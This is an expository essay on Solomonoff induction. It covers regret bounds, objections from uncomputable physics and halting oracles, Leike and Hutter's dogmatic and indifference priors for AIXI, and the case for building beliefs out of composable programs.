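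For example, a meteorologist might believe that the weather depends on starting values with infinitely many uncomputable digits. Her forecasts still come from a program that rounds those values and runs for an hour. That program is on the agent's list of hypotheses, even if the atmosphere she believes in is not. In this sense, the hypotheses are models of the world rather than possible worlds, and a computable model can be useful even if the world is uncomputable. Such a model could describe the whole universe, or it could be a rule of thumb that predicts tomorrow's weather from today's.

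The agent's calculations are the same whether we treat its hypotheses as methods of prediction or as ways the world might be. Sterkenburg points out that, if we treat them as methods, the convergence theorem means that someone who fully believes a method on the agent's list must be certain that the agent's predictions will converge to that method's.

Dai conceded the next day that a computable person could not beat M in a prediction game, even by coming to believe in uncomputable physics. He wondered instead about people who could use such physics to think uncomputable thoughts. The defence depends on an assumption about minds, that no such reasoner exists.

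### The regret bound

The claim that the agent does nearly as well as any method on its list has a short proof. Log loss, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a method gave to what happened. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit and 1/4 costs two. The probabilities that a method gives to successive digits multiply to the probability of the whole string, so their logarithms add, and the method's total loss on the string x is −log₂ μᵢ(x). The agent's total loss is −log₂ ξ(x). Dominance then gives the bound in three lines:

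ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x)

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i)

regret = −log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ μᵢ(x)) ≤ −log₂ w(i)

The bound holds for every finite string x, whether x comes from a program, a coin, a halting oracle or an adversary.

Suppose a rival method has a 100-bit program and the prior gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent's total regret is then at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. This averages at most 0.01 bit per observation over 10,000 observations, and at most 0.0001 bit over a million. In the 10,000-observation case, the agent's probability for what happened was, on a geometric average, at least 99.3% of the rival's. If the rival predicts every digit correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, so the agent's total loss is at most 100 bits. The agent loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 100 times.

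To see where the constant comes from, imagine gamblers who each divide their whole fortune between 0 and 1 before every digit, in proportion to a method's probabilities. A bookmaker pays back double the money placed on the right digit. After n digits, a gambler who follows method i has multiplied their fortune by 2ⁿ μᵢ(x). The mixture is like an investor who gives each gambler a fraction w(i) of a starting fortune and never moves money between them. However much the other gamblers lose, the investor still owns the share given to the best one. If that share began as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the starting fortune, it has to double 100 times to equal the whole starting fortune.

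The bound also applies to sequences that no hypothesis on the list describes. For example, the earlier agent with only two hypotheses, a fair coin with prior 0.9 and "nothing but 1s" with prior 0.1, might see ten 1s followed by endless 0s. After the ten 1s, it has lost 3.3 bits, while a forecaster who always assumes a fair coin has lost 10. On the first 0, the agent loses 7.8 bits and the coin forecaster loses one, which wipes out the agent's lead. The agent never learns the pattern, so from then on both lose one bit per digit, and the agent stays −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bit, behind the fair coin, the better of its two hypotheses for this sequence.

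### Does a small regret mean good predictions?

The bound limits only the agent's running total loss. As the first 0 in that example illustrates, an agent that is ahead can lose its lead through one very bad prediction, and it can then build another lead and lose that too. Sterkenburg considers a stronger guarantee, that the agent's predictions converge to the actual digits whenever some method's predictions do, and says this is too much to ask. If a rival's total loss is finite, the agent's is too, and the agent's predictions converge. But a rival can converge so slowly that its total loss is infinite, and then the bound allows the agent to make occasional large errors forever.

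Dai raised a different difficulty in June 2009, using a contest in which players guess one binary digit per round and score only for correct guesses. Someone with a computer more powerful than any Turing machine works out which digit M assigns the higher probability and always presents the other one. An agent that guesses according to M is wrong every time. A rival who always guesses 0 is right whenever the agent guesses 1. Dai argues that this must happen infinitely often, so the rival's lead grows without limit.

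Yudkowsky replied that the guarantee concerns log loss, and that in this contest he would expect M's probabilities to approach one half. The regret bound confirms this. The agent gives every actual digit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per round, while the fair-coin method loses exactly one. If the fair-coin method has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, the agent's losses in excess of one bit per round total at most 10 bits over the infinite sequence. The excess per round must therefore shrink to zero, so the agent's probabilities approach one half. Although the agent is always wrong, it becomes almost exactly as unsure as it should be. A forecaster who was certain of 0 every time would incur an infinite loss at the first 1.

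Yudkowsky also complained that the contest needs an adversary who can outthink the agent. Such an adversary could defeat any fixed rule for guessing, so the contest is a poor reason to prefer some other rule. Dai then offered an example without an adversary, a sequence of runs of 1s separated by single 0s. The lengths of the runs are busy beaver numbers, which grow faster than any computable function. A bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A bet on 0 pays 1 if a 0 comes up and nothing otherwise. Dai argues that a person who knows the rule behind the sequence can prove that always betting on 1 is best after the first few rounds. An agent that uses M gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at any position that can be described briefly in terms of the past, such as the point where a run reaches twice the length of the last one. It therefore bets on 0 at these positions, and in all the later runs it is wrong.

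In this game the person never calculates a probability for the next digit. Dai argues that people can sometimes prove that one choice has a higher expected payoff than another without being able to compute either payoff, so a computable way of making decisions need not rest on a computable measure. If he is right, computable measures do not cover every way a computable person can reason. In his example the agent can fall behind by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per round, but the total shortfall grows without limit. A bound on log loss therefore does not guarantee a bound on every other kind of loss.

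### Reichenbach's version of the argument

Reichenbach's method was the "straight rule", which is to assume that the frequency observed so far will persist. If 60% of the digits so far were 1s, we estimate that 60% will be 1s in the long run, and revise the estimate as more digits arrive. These estimates will approach the limiting frequency if there is one, and if there isn't, no method can find it. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* describes this as an argument that induction is optimal, since it is guaranteed to be no worse than any alternative and may be better.

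One objection to the argument is that a clairvoyant might predict every digit correctly even if the digits have no stable frequency. Reichenbach replied that her success would itself be a regularity, so someone who applied induction to her track record would learn to trust her. But someone using the straight rule still could not predict the digits from the digits alone.

The mixture handles the clairvoyant better. If she announces each digit in advance, her announcements are part of the agent's observations, and "predict whatever she announces" is a short program on the agent's list. Each success raises this program's weight relative to its competitors. The regret bound also limits the agent's loss while it discovers her talent. Reichenbach could only guarantee that the straight rule would succeed eventually. The same guarantee holds for a rule that adds an arbitrary error to the observed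 frequency and lets the error fade after a million digits, because both rules have the same limit.

Salmon acknowledges in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction* that Reichenbach's arguments did not persuade most other philosophers. Some of the arbitrariness survives in the mixture, since any positive weights yield a regret bound and M still depends on the choice of universal machine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. This is true, but like Reichenbach's guarantee, it is about the long run.

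A more basic limitation of both arguments is that if no computable method does better than guessing, the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as guessing. The bound is therefore a reason to use the agent's method, but not to believe that the agent's predictions are accurate. The reliability defence does give a reason to believe they are accurate, but it assumes that the source is computable.

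### A rival with a very long program

A constant of 100 bits is easy to ignore, but the constant grows with the length of the rival's program. Suppose the rival is a human expert, and the shortest program for her method has to describe her whole brain. A brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even one bit per synapse makes 10¹⁴ bits. One yes-or-no prediction every second for eighty years is about 2.5 billion predictions. The bound then allows an average regret of 40,000 bits per prediction, which makes the bound useless, because giving every answer a probability of one half loses only one bit per prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, make the same point about deterministic sequences. If the shortest program for the sequence is longer than the agent's lifetime, the agent has no guarantee of ever doing well.

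One reply is that the methods people can state are short. Laplace's rule for the unknown coin takes a line, and a statistics textbook with a million characters takes about 8 million bits before compression. If a method can be written down and taught, an agent can catch up with it after a realistic amount of data. This is a good reply for scientific theories and explicit forecasting rules, but it doesn't cover much of human skill, which people can't explain, such as a doctor's ability to recognize a disease at a glance.

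But 10¹⁴ bits is probably too pessimistic even for the doctor. Much of what her synapses store came from experience, and an agent with the same experience does not need a program that lists it in advance. Many of her other synapses have no effect on her diagnoses. The bound applies to every method on the list, so the agent's total loss is also within the corresponding constant of the loss of any shorter program that would have made the same diagnoses. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a related result for a version of Solomonoff's predictor with access to an oracle. The regret bound holds for every sequence of observations, and its size depends on how much information the rival has about them.

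That paper also gives a bound for data drawn from a computable measure. On average, nobody can predict better than the true probabilities, so a bound on the agent's average regret against the true measure also holds against every rival, computable or not. It depends on the complexity of the source rather than the rival's. If a law with a 1,000-bit program governs the data, then a human brain, or even a reasoner with a halting oracle, can gain an average lead of only about 1,000 bits over the agent. The world's computability therefore still matters, because without it the agent has no guarantee against uncomputable rivals and only a weak one against very complicated ones.

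### An agent that has to act

So far the agent has only made predictions, which did not affect the digits. Hutter's AIXI also acts. It spreads its belief over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Each environment is a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen prior can trap such an agent, even if the prior gives positive weight to every computable environment.

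Leike and Hutter build their "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a small number ε, such as 0.01. They construct an environment that behaves exactly as the agent's original mixture predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. The new prior gives this environment an extra weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2. No weight becomes zero, so the prior is still universal.

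While the agent follows the policy, the hell environment gives its observations the same probabilities as the original mixture does, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent's belief in hell stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. Its expected reward for departing from the policy is at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01, so it obeys as long as it expects to average more than 0.01 by doing so. If it earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right, the agent will still follow the policy and average 1/3, although it could average 1/2 by guessing at random.

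Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" leaves an agent with no reason to prefer any action, if the agent cares only about its first m steps and has two possible actions at each. The prior uses a universal machine whose programs all begin with m extra random bits, one per step. When a step's bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one. Every pattern of swaps is equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime and each lifetime requires a different machine. But they, too, lack a general definition of "natural".

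The regret bound compares methods on the same data, so it doesn't prevent these failures. A predictor learns what every method would have scored on each digit, but an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it took. If it never departs from a policy, it never learns that departing would have been safe.

The dogmatic agent can still make excellent predictions along the path it takes. Hutter had already proved that in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy converges to the true value. Dominance also gives a guarantee in other environments, because the dogmatic mixture assigns every history at least ε/2 times the probability that the original mixture assigns it. For ε = 0.01, the dogmatic agent's total log loss on what it observes is therefore at most about 7.6 bits more than the original agent's would be for the same actions and observations.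 The agent that averages a reward of 1/3 will correctly predict that average. Its only serious mistake is about what would happen if it did something else, and a single nonzero reward after departing from its policy would refute the hell environment.

An agent that cares only about its next reward escapes the trap in prediction tasks, because the threat of endless punishment later doesn't affect its choices. For agents that look further ahead, Leike and Hutter discuss adding deliberate exploration. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually comes close to the best possible reward on average over time, whatever universal machine defines its prior. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward, and it may end up in a situation that no later action can get it out of.

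## What does the agent lose if something in the world is uncomputable?

An agent that uses M does nearly as well as any computable method, but every computable method might do badly in some worlds. Leaving aside whether physics allows a device with uncomputable output, if the agent met one, its loss would depend on how much regularity the output contains. Whether that loss matters depends on whether anyone else could do better.

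The agent loses little if a coin's bias is an uncomputable number, because its list of hypotheses includes Laplace's rule for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose n tosses give s heads, and let A be the number of ways to arrange s heads among n tosses. The true bias gives all A arrangements the same probability, so each has probability at most 1/A. Laplace's rule gives each a probability of 1/(A(n + 1)). Someone who knew the exact bias would therefore do better than Laplace's rule by at most log₂(n + 1) bits, or about 20 bits after a million tosses, and the agent does worse than Laplace's rule by at most a constant. Hutter argues more generally in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that M matches or beats every computable mixture, up to a constant, even if the source is uncomputable.

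### Digits that look like coin flips

A harder case is a device that prints the digits of Chaitin's constant, written Ω. Take a universal machine whose programs mark their own ends, so that no program is the beginning of another, and flip a coin for each digit the machine reads. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Ω is the probability that the machine eventually halts. As a formula,

Ω = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

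where the sum runs over all programs p that halt. The exact value depends on the choice of machine.

The digits of Ω are incompressible: any program that outputs the first n digits is at most a constant shorter than n bits. This is because the first n digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. To find these programs, one can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−length(p)) to a running total whenever a program p halts. Once the total reaches the number given by the first n digits, no other program of n bits or fewer can halt, because it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω. One can then list the outputs of all the programs of up to n bits that have halted and find the first string not on the list. The shortest program for this string has more than n bits. But the string can be computed from the first n digits of Ω, so a program for those digits cannot be much shorter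 than n bits either.

Incompressible digits are as hard to predict as coin flips. The agent's total loss on the first n digits of Ω stays within a constant of n bits, which is the loss from giving every digit a probability of one half. No computable forecaster can do much better. The agent's loss exceeds any computable forecaster's by at most a constant, so if one did much better, the agent would too.

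Imagine that Alice predicts with M and Bob is an ordinary person. Bob finds an orb in space that emits binary digits, and he decides that they are the digits of Ω. He has worked out the first ten by proving which short programs halt, and all ten match. Alice asks him for the eleventh. He can't calculate it, so he has to give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. His theory has gained him ten bits over coin flipping, and it will gain him more only if he can prove more digits. Chaitin showed that a fixed set of true axioms settles only finitely many digits of Ω, so at some point Bob will be unable to prove any more.

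Bob then uses the orb to predict something else. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one. If this program is 1,000 bits long, Bob can read the first 1,000 digits off the orb and use the procedure above to find out whether the program ever halts. If it doesn't, he can safely predict that nobody will publish a valid counterexample. But his procedure is a computable way of turning the orb's digits into forecasts, so it is on Alice's list. She can therefore learn from the digits without predicting them, and she can fall behind Bob only by a constant.

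In practice, Bob would gain nothing from this method. The time it takes to extract the answers from n digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of n, and he would not finish in his lifetime. Running time does not affect the probabilities M assigns.

### A printer that solves the halting problem

Suppose we replace the orb with the printer connected to a halting oracle, which prints a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that runs forever. The printout is uncomputable but far from random. If you know that exactly three of the first eight programs halt, you can work out all eight digits from that count alone. You run the programs in parallel until three have stopped, and then you know that the other five never will.

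The number of the first million programs that halt has at most 20 binary digits, so 20 bits are enough to determine which of them halt. J. Barzdins proved a general version of this in 1968. *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) states the result for any set of numbers whose members a program can list. Someone who knows n needs at most log₂ n + c further bits, where c is a constant, to reconstruct which of the first n numbers belong to the set.

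The agent doesn't know in advance how many answers it will see. A program that prints exactly the first million answers has to contain the number one million and how many of the first million programs halt. These two numbers take about 40 bits, plus a few to mark where one ends and a fixed overhead for the instructions. Kummer, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets*, shows that for some sets of this kind, there are infinitely many n for which no description of exactly the first n answers is much shorter than 2 log₂ n bits.

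A program can use 30 bits instead of 40, because M counts every program whose output begins with the observed answers, including programs that print more. The program can therefore print the first 2²⁰ (1,048,576) answers instead of exactly a million. It needs 9 bits to specify the exponent in a code that marks its own end, and 21 bits for how many of the first 2²⁰ programs halt. If the instructions take another 300 bits, the agent's total loss on a million answers is at most about 330 bits. So even an agent that is certain there are no halting oracles gives an oracle's answer a probability of one half or less at most about 330 times in a million.

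On some sequences of this kind, every computable rival does much worse than the agent. Daylight and colleagues also describe a harder result of Barzdins's, about a set whose members a program can list, but only slowly. Under any computable limit on running time, reconstructing the first n answers takes at least a fixed fraction of n bits of information. A computable measure can be used to encode a string in about as many bits as the measure loses on it, and to decode it within such a time limit. The total loss of every computable rival on this set therefore grows in proportion to n, while the agent's grows like log n. The agent has this advantage because M is uncomputable and gives weight to programs that wait for the last halting program to stop, however long that takes.

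### Why the loss never stops growing

A rival with its own halting oracle would lose nothing on the printout, and the agent would slowly fall further behind it. The agent's total loss grows without limit on every uncomputable sequence, because a sequence must be computable if the probability M gives its beginnings never drops below some fixed positive number. Levin included this result in his 1971 dissertation, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010). It is closely related to a theorem by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro that a program that can flip coins has zero probability of printing any particular uncomputable sequence.

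*Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) gives a short proof that a sequence is computable if M's probability for its beginnings never falls below some positive number. Suppose that probability falls towards 0.001 as the beginnings get longer, but never goes below it. At some point it drops below 0.0012. After that, the two possible one-digit continuations can't both have a probability above 0.0006, because their sum would exceed 0.0012. The correct one always has at least 0.001. A program can therefore approximate M from below for both continuations until one passes 0.0006, print that digit, and repeat. Given the beginning of the sequence, the program prints all the rest, so the sequence is computable.

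We can also work out how fast the loss grows for the printer. Suppose the programs are numbered in order of length. For any fraction with j binary digits, some program adds up Ω from below and halts if the total exceeds that fraction. There are about 2^j such fractions, and their programs are all among the first C × 2^j, for some constant C. The first n answers therefore determine about log₂ n digits of Ω. Since the agent can't predict those digits much better than chance, its loss on the printout is at least about log₂ n bits.

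Combined with the earlier upper bound, this means the agent loses about one bit, on average, each time the number of answers doubles. It would lose roughly another 10 bits between the millionth answer and the billionth.

### Learning one device from another

Suppose an agent watches two orbs. The first emits an uncomputable sequence of digits, and the second repeats each digit before the next one appears. A child would soon learn to predict the second orb, even if nobody can predict the first. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) investigated whether Solomonoff's method learns patterns of this kind, which they say experts had failed to answer for six years.

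Suppose a rival forecaster gives each digit from the first orb a probability of one half, then expects the second orb to copy it. After a million pairs, the rival has lost a million bits, while a forecaster who ignores the connection has lost two million. If the agent gives the rival a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the regret bound implies that the agent has lost at most 1,000,100 bits. But the bound covers the total loss for both orbs, so it does not imply that the agent's probability for the copied digit approaches 1.

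That depends on whether M is normalized. M's probabilities for the next digit add up to less than 1. Suppose that M gives a probability of 0.3 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, which leaves 0.6 for the sequence ending. Normalizing M divides the first two numbers by their sum, making them 0.75 and 0.25. Solomonoff used and defended the normalized version. Most later researchers kept the unnormalized one because it was easier to work with and the difference seldom mattered.

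Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalized M does learn to predict the second orb. Their theorem considers a program that reads the digits so far and either predicts the next one or makes no prediction. If the program makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence, and all of them are correct, then normalized M's probability for the right digit approaches 1 at the positions where the program makes a prediction, whatever the other digits are. For example, normalized M eventually learns to predict the characters shown in images if a computable rule connects each image to its character, even if the images come from no computable source.

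The proof compares programs that continue the pattern with programs that break it at the next digit. Because the pattern is computable, one can alter any program that breaks it so that it halts immediately after its first mistake. A program that halts at a particular place must contain information about where to halt, which a program that continues doesn't need. By a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, the total weight of programs that halt at exactly the present position becomes negligible, as the sequence grows, compared with the weight of all programs that print the digits so far. The wrong digit's share of the weight therefore shrinks to zero.

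The predicting program has to return an answer for every beginning of the actual sequence, but not for every possible string. For example, a device might display programs that all produce some output, each followed by the first digit of its output. Normalized M learns to predict these digits, even though there may be no single time limit within which all the programs produce them.

The theorem may not hold if the predicting program sometimes runs forever instead of giving a prediction. For example, a program could correctly predict all the 1s in the halting printout by running each listed program until it stopped, but it would never return an answer for the 0s. Lattimore and colleagues suspected that their result fails for some such programs. They also left open how quickly normalized M learns a pattern, so their guarantee applies only in the long run.

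### How M can fail with a small regret

Without normalization, the agent can fail to learn even a simple copying pattern. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which every second digit copies the one before it, yet M's probability for the copied digit falls short of 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

They first build a finite string after which, according to M, the sequence will probably end. They choose a small threshold, such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and start with the empty string. They then approximate M from below for the two possible next digits, and whenever one continuation passes the threshold, they add the other digit. Each added digit gives up more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the available probability, so the process must eventually stop adding digits. At that point, neither continuation has a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But the finished string is much more probable than that, because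 a short program can print it by carrying out this procedure. Besides the procedure, the program needs only the number 100, which takes about 13 bits.

Ignoring constants, the string therefore has a probability of at least 2⁻¹³, while its two continuations together have at most 2⁻⁹⁹. Nearly all of the string's probability comes from programs that print it and then nothing more. One of them is the short program, which waits forever for M to pass the threshold again.

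Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings and then write each digit twice. When the agent has seen the last digit of an original string but not yet its copy, a fixed fraction of M's weight belongs to programs that will print nothing more. M's probability for the copy is therefore below 1 by at least a fixed amount infinitely often.

Each of these failures adds at least some fixed fraction of a bit to the agent's loss, so its total loss on the copied digits is infinite. Yet its regret against the rival who expects copies is bounded, and that rival loses nothing on the copies and exactly one bit on each of the other digits. The agent must therefore predict the other digits better than chance, with a total gain that grows without limit.

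The construction makes this gain possible. M assigns any string of length n a probability of at least a fixed fraction of 2⁻ⁿ, so a string whose continuations all have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less must be about 100 digits long or longer. The rival loses one bit on each of its digits. If the sequence begins with this string, the agent loses only about 13 bits plus a constant in total on the string, even after the digits are doubled. It can therefore lose many bits when the sequence continues after all and still do better than the rival.

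The agent's mistake is to expect the sequence to end. M's probability for the wrong digit approaches zero, while its probability for the copy always stays above a fixed positive constant. So if the agent only had to say which digit was more likely, it would eventually choose the copy every time.

Normalization therefore seems worthwhile if the agent knows that more digits are coming. It can only raise the probabilities M gives to strings, so the regret bound still holds. A program can no longer approximate the normalized distribution from below. But the agent predicts with conditional probabilities, which are only limit computable even for the original M, so normalization makes prediction no harder.

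### Can the agent believe in an oracle?

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai argues that an agent with Solomonoff's prior could never realize that the prior is wrong. Suppose a black box keeps solving hard mathematical problems, and every answer that anyone can check is correct. A person might come to believe that the box contains a halting oracle, but the agent never could, because its prior for that hypothesis is zero.

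It is also hard to see what could justify assigning uncomputable hypotheses zero probability at the start. A prior is supposed to represent the agent's beliefs before it has any evidence, and mathematicians can describe worlds with halting oracles without contradiction. Physics might give us reasons to think our world isn't one of them, but an agent that has observed nothing doesn't have those reasons.

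One reply is that the agent treats the box as someone who believes it is an oracle would. Some of the programs on the agent's list use the box's answer whenever they need to know whether a search will end. We could reasonably describe such a program as trusting the box to be an oracle, though the program contains no statement that it is one. If believing in the oracle helps a person make better forecasts, the regret bound applies to those forecasts too.

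But the believer still thinks the printer may be right forever, while the agent is certain that it will eventually make a mistake or stop, because M gives the infinite halting printout a probability of zero. Since the agent loses about one bit each time the number of answers doubles, after n correct answers it typically gives a probability of about one half to the next n all being correct. Similarly, after a million successes, Laplace's rule gives a probability of about one half to another million without a failure, and zero to an endless run.

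The agent expects a mistake for a reason similar to the one for suspecting that the crystal with the halting flashes contains an ordinary computer that stops running slow programs before they halt. The agent's program for the first 2²⁰ answers stops waiting for more programs to halt once a certain number have. If that number is too low, the agent's program will wrongly classify a slow program as one that never halts. When the printer's output shows that a number is too low, the agent moves on to a higher one, and this can go on forever.

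This disagreement doesn't have to affect anything people can check, since they often can't tell whether a running program will ever stop. When the printer prints that a program runs forever, the believer predicts that the program will never halt, and the agent can learn to predict the same.

Dai also points out that the usual guarantee assumes forecasters express their probabilities as numerals. A person can write down a formula without being able to calculate its value. For example, the believer could predict that the next digit will be 1 if the next program halts and 0 otherwise. Someone with a halting oracle could score this forecast. If the printer is right, the believer's loss would be zero, while the agent would lose about log₂ n bits on n answers. The believer can't convert the formula into a bet on the next digit, but a formula can still help with decisions, as in Dai's busy beaver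 game.

The more basic objection is that we want to understand the printer as well as predict it. The halting rule explains why the printer's answers never contradict a proof, and why a second printer connected to the same oracle would give the same answers. The agent has only a changing collection of programs that fit the answers so far, each of which will eventually make a mistake or stop printing. This objection seems right, but how much it matters depends on why we restricted the agent to computable hypotheses. If the hypotheses are supposed to be all the ways the world might be, the agent has ruled out the truth and can never correct its mistake. If they are methods of prediction, the agent has no false belief about the printer, but it also has no account of what the printer is.

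## Why build beliefs out of programs if the universe may not be one?

A meteorologist's forecasting program can be useful even if the atmosphere is uncomputable. She can also build it from parts she understands, such as a rule for the seasons and a rule for air pressure. An agent restricted to computable hypotheses can likewise build its beliefs by combining programs. The case for using programs then depends on how well they combine, whatever the universe consists of.

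Many statisticians already describe their beliefs in probabilistic programming languages, by writing programs that make random choices and print a possible outcome. Ackerman, Freer and Roy observe in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010) that the most expressive of these languages can all describe the same class of distributions, the computable ones.

The argument from composition mainly supports including programs among the agent's hypotheses. To justify leaving out all other hypotheses, one must also show that the agent loses little without them.

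### Combining simple beliefs into complex ones

The simplest way to combine beliefs is to mix them. The agent whose only hypotheses were a fair coin and "nothing but 1s" did this. If programs can compute the beliefs and their weights, a program can also compute the mixture.

Programs can also form chains, in which the output of one is the input of the next. For example, one program might give low pressure tomorrow a probability of 0.4, and another might give rain a probability of 0.8 after low pressure and 0.1 after high pressure. Together they give rain a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. A program can also branch, giving 0 and 1 equal probability after every 1 but giving another 0 a probability of 0.9 after every 0.

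Finally, a program can transform the outcomes of another. For example, writing each digit of a fair coin's record twice yields a belief that gives 0011 a probability of 1/4 and 0110 a probability of zero. The resulting belief is computable as long as the transformation keeps producing output. Deleting every 0 fails this condition if the record might continue with 0s forever, because the output would then stop.

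Sterkenburg notes that every probability distribution over infinite sequences can be produced by applying some mathematical function to fair coin flips. The computable measures are those for which a machine can do this and gets stuck with probability zero. For example, a machine can imitate a coin that lands on 1 a third of the time by reading fair flips as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, and printing a 1 if the number is below 1/3. In binary, 1/3 is 0.010101…, so the first flip that breaks this pattern determines what the machine prints. This takes two flips on average, and the machine gets stuck only if the flips follow the pattern forever.

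Because one universal machine runs all of these programs, any part can call any other. The machine can also use new ways of describing beliefs. If someone invents a notation for grammars or chemical reactions and gives it mechanical rules, a program can interpret it. The agent needs only one interpreter to use every belief that the notation can express.

### How close can a computable belief come to an uncomputable one?

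For records of limited length, a computable belief can come as close as we like to any other belief. A belief gives each of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n a probability, which may be an uncomputable number. A program can store a table of fractions close to these probabilities, rounding all but one down and giving the remainder to the last so that they add up to 1. The table also covers shorter strings, because the probability that a record begins with 01 is the sum of the entries for strings that begin with 01. After n digits, the program can give 0 and 1 equal probability at each step.

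The restriction to computable hypotheses therefore makes an unavoidable difference only in the limit. Each length may need a different table, and no single program matches an uncomputable belief at every length and to every precision. But the difference can take a long time to matter. Rounding the bias of a nearly fair coin down to 20 binary digits introduces an error of less than one millionth. On average, this adds less than one bit of log loss in total over the first 380 billion tosses.

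This shows that the agent can approximate what it leaves out, but it is only a weak argument for programs, since an agent that considered only lookup tables could approximate the same beliefs. But tables are a very poor way to learn. A table for 20 binary digits has about a million entries, and one for 300 has more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the agent treats the entries as unrelated, it can't use what it learns about one string to predict another.

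### Paying for a rule once

A program can describe a rule once and use it many times, which can keep the program short. Under the form of dominance in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), each extra bit in a machine's description halves the weight that the agent's prior, M, is guaranteed to give to the machine's output distribution.

Suppose an agent observes a town's electricity demand, river level and ice cream sales in a single sequence. All three series follow the same seasonal rule, which takes 40 bits to describe, and each has 10 bits of its own detail, such as the date of its peak. Three separate programs would each contain the rule, taking 3 × (40 + 10) = 150 bits in total. A single program that stores the rule as a subroutine and calls it three times needs only 40 + 3 × 10 = 70 bits, ignoring the few bits that the calls take. The single program therefore gets 2⁸⁰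 times as much weight, a factor of about 10²⁴. With ten such series, a single program would need 140 bits, while separate programs would need 500.

The saving also changes what the agent expects from a series it has never seen. Suppose it has learned the rule from the first two series, and one bit in its programs specifies whether the third reuses that rule or has a new one. Half of the weight goes to reuse, and the other half is divided among the many possible new rules. So before seeing any data from the third series, the agent gives the learned rule a probability of at least 1/2. An agent with an independent prior for each series would give it only about 2⁻⁴⁰. If the third series follows an unrelated rule, the agent that considered reuse loses about one bit relative to the independent agent.

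The shared subroutine is the reason evidence about rivers should affect a forecast about ice cream. A table can store the resulting probabilities, but it leaves out that reason.

### Do people compose concepts like this?

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum tested a model of this kind on handwritten characters in 2015. The model treats a character as a small random program that chooses a number of strokes, builds each stroke from a set of simpler movements, determines where each stroke starts relative to the others, and adds the variation found in human handwriting. It learned these movements from 30 alphabets and reused them for new alphabets.

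In the main test, people and models saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, the program-based model 3.3%, and a standard deep neural network 13.5%. The program-based model could also draw new versions of a character from a single example. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

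These error rates show that composing parts can make learning efficient, but not that people learn this way. In 2017, Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported a 1.5% error rate for a neural network that compares images directly, with no description of strokes. A model can evidently match human accuracy on this task without human concepts.

Samuel Planton, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found more direct evidence in 2021, using sequences built from two sounds or two images. Participants learned a short sequence and then tried to notice when one item was wrong. The researchers described each sequence in a small formal language with instructions for repeating, alternating and nesting patterns. Sequences were harder to remember when their shortest description was longer, and description length predicted performance better than six rival measures. Part of the effect came from simple habits, such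 as expecting the sound that usually comes next, but description length improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for these habits.

A language of nested repetitions is far weaker than a universal machine, so these experiments are better evidence for reusable parts than for a prior over all programs. The parts also may not be explicit instructions. Lake and Marco Baroni showed in 2023 that a neural network can learn to recombine new words about as systematically as people do, after practising on many small artificial languages. The experiments do suggest that learners with little data benefit from composing concepts, and that benefit does not depend on whether the universe is a program.

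### A random program or a weighted list?

Solomonoff's M can be read more literally, as if a randomly chosen program had produced the universe, because its definition has a universal machine receive random coin flips and print the agent's observations. The Bayesian mixture is just a list of hypotheses with weights, so it doesn't suggest this. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) that the two constructions yield the same class of priors, if the mixture includes all lower semicomputable semimeasures and its weights meet a similar computability condition.

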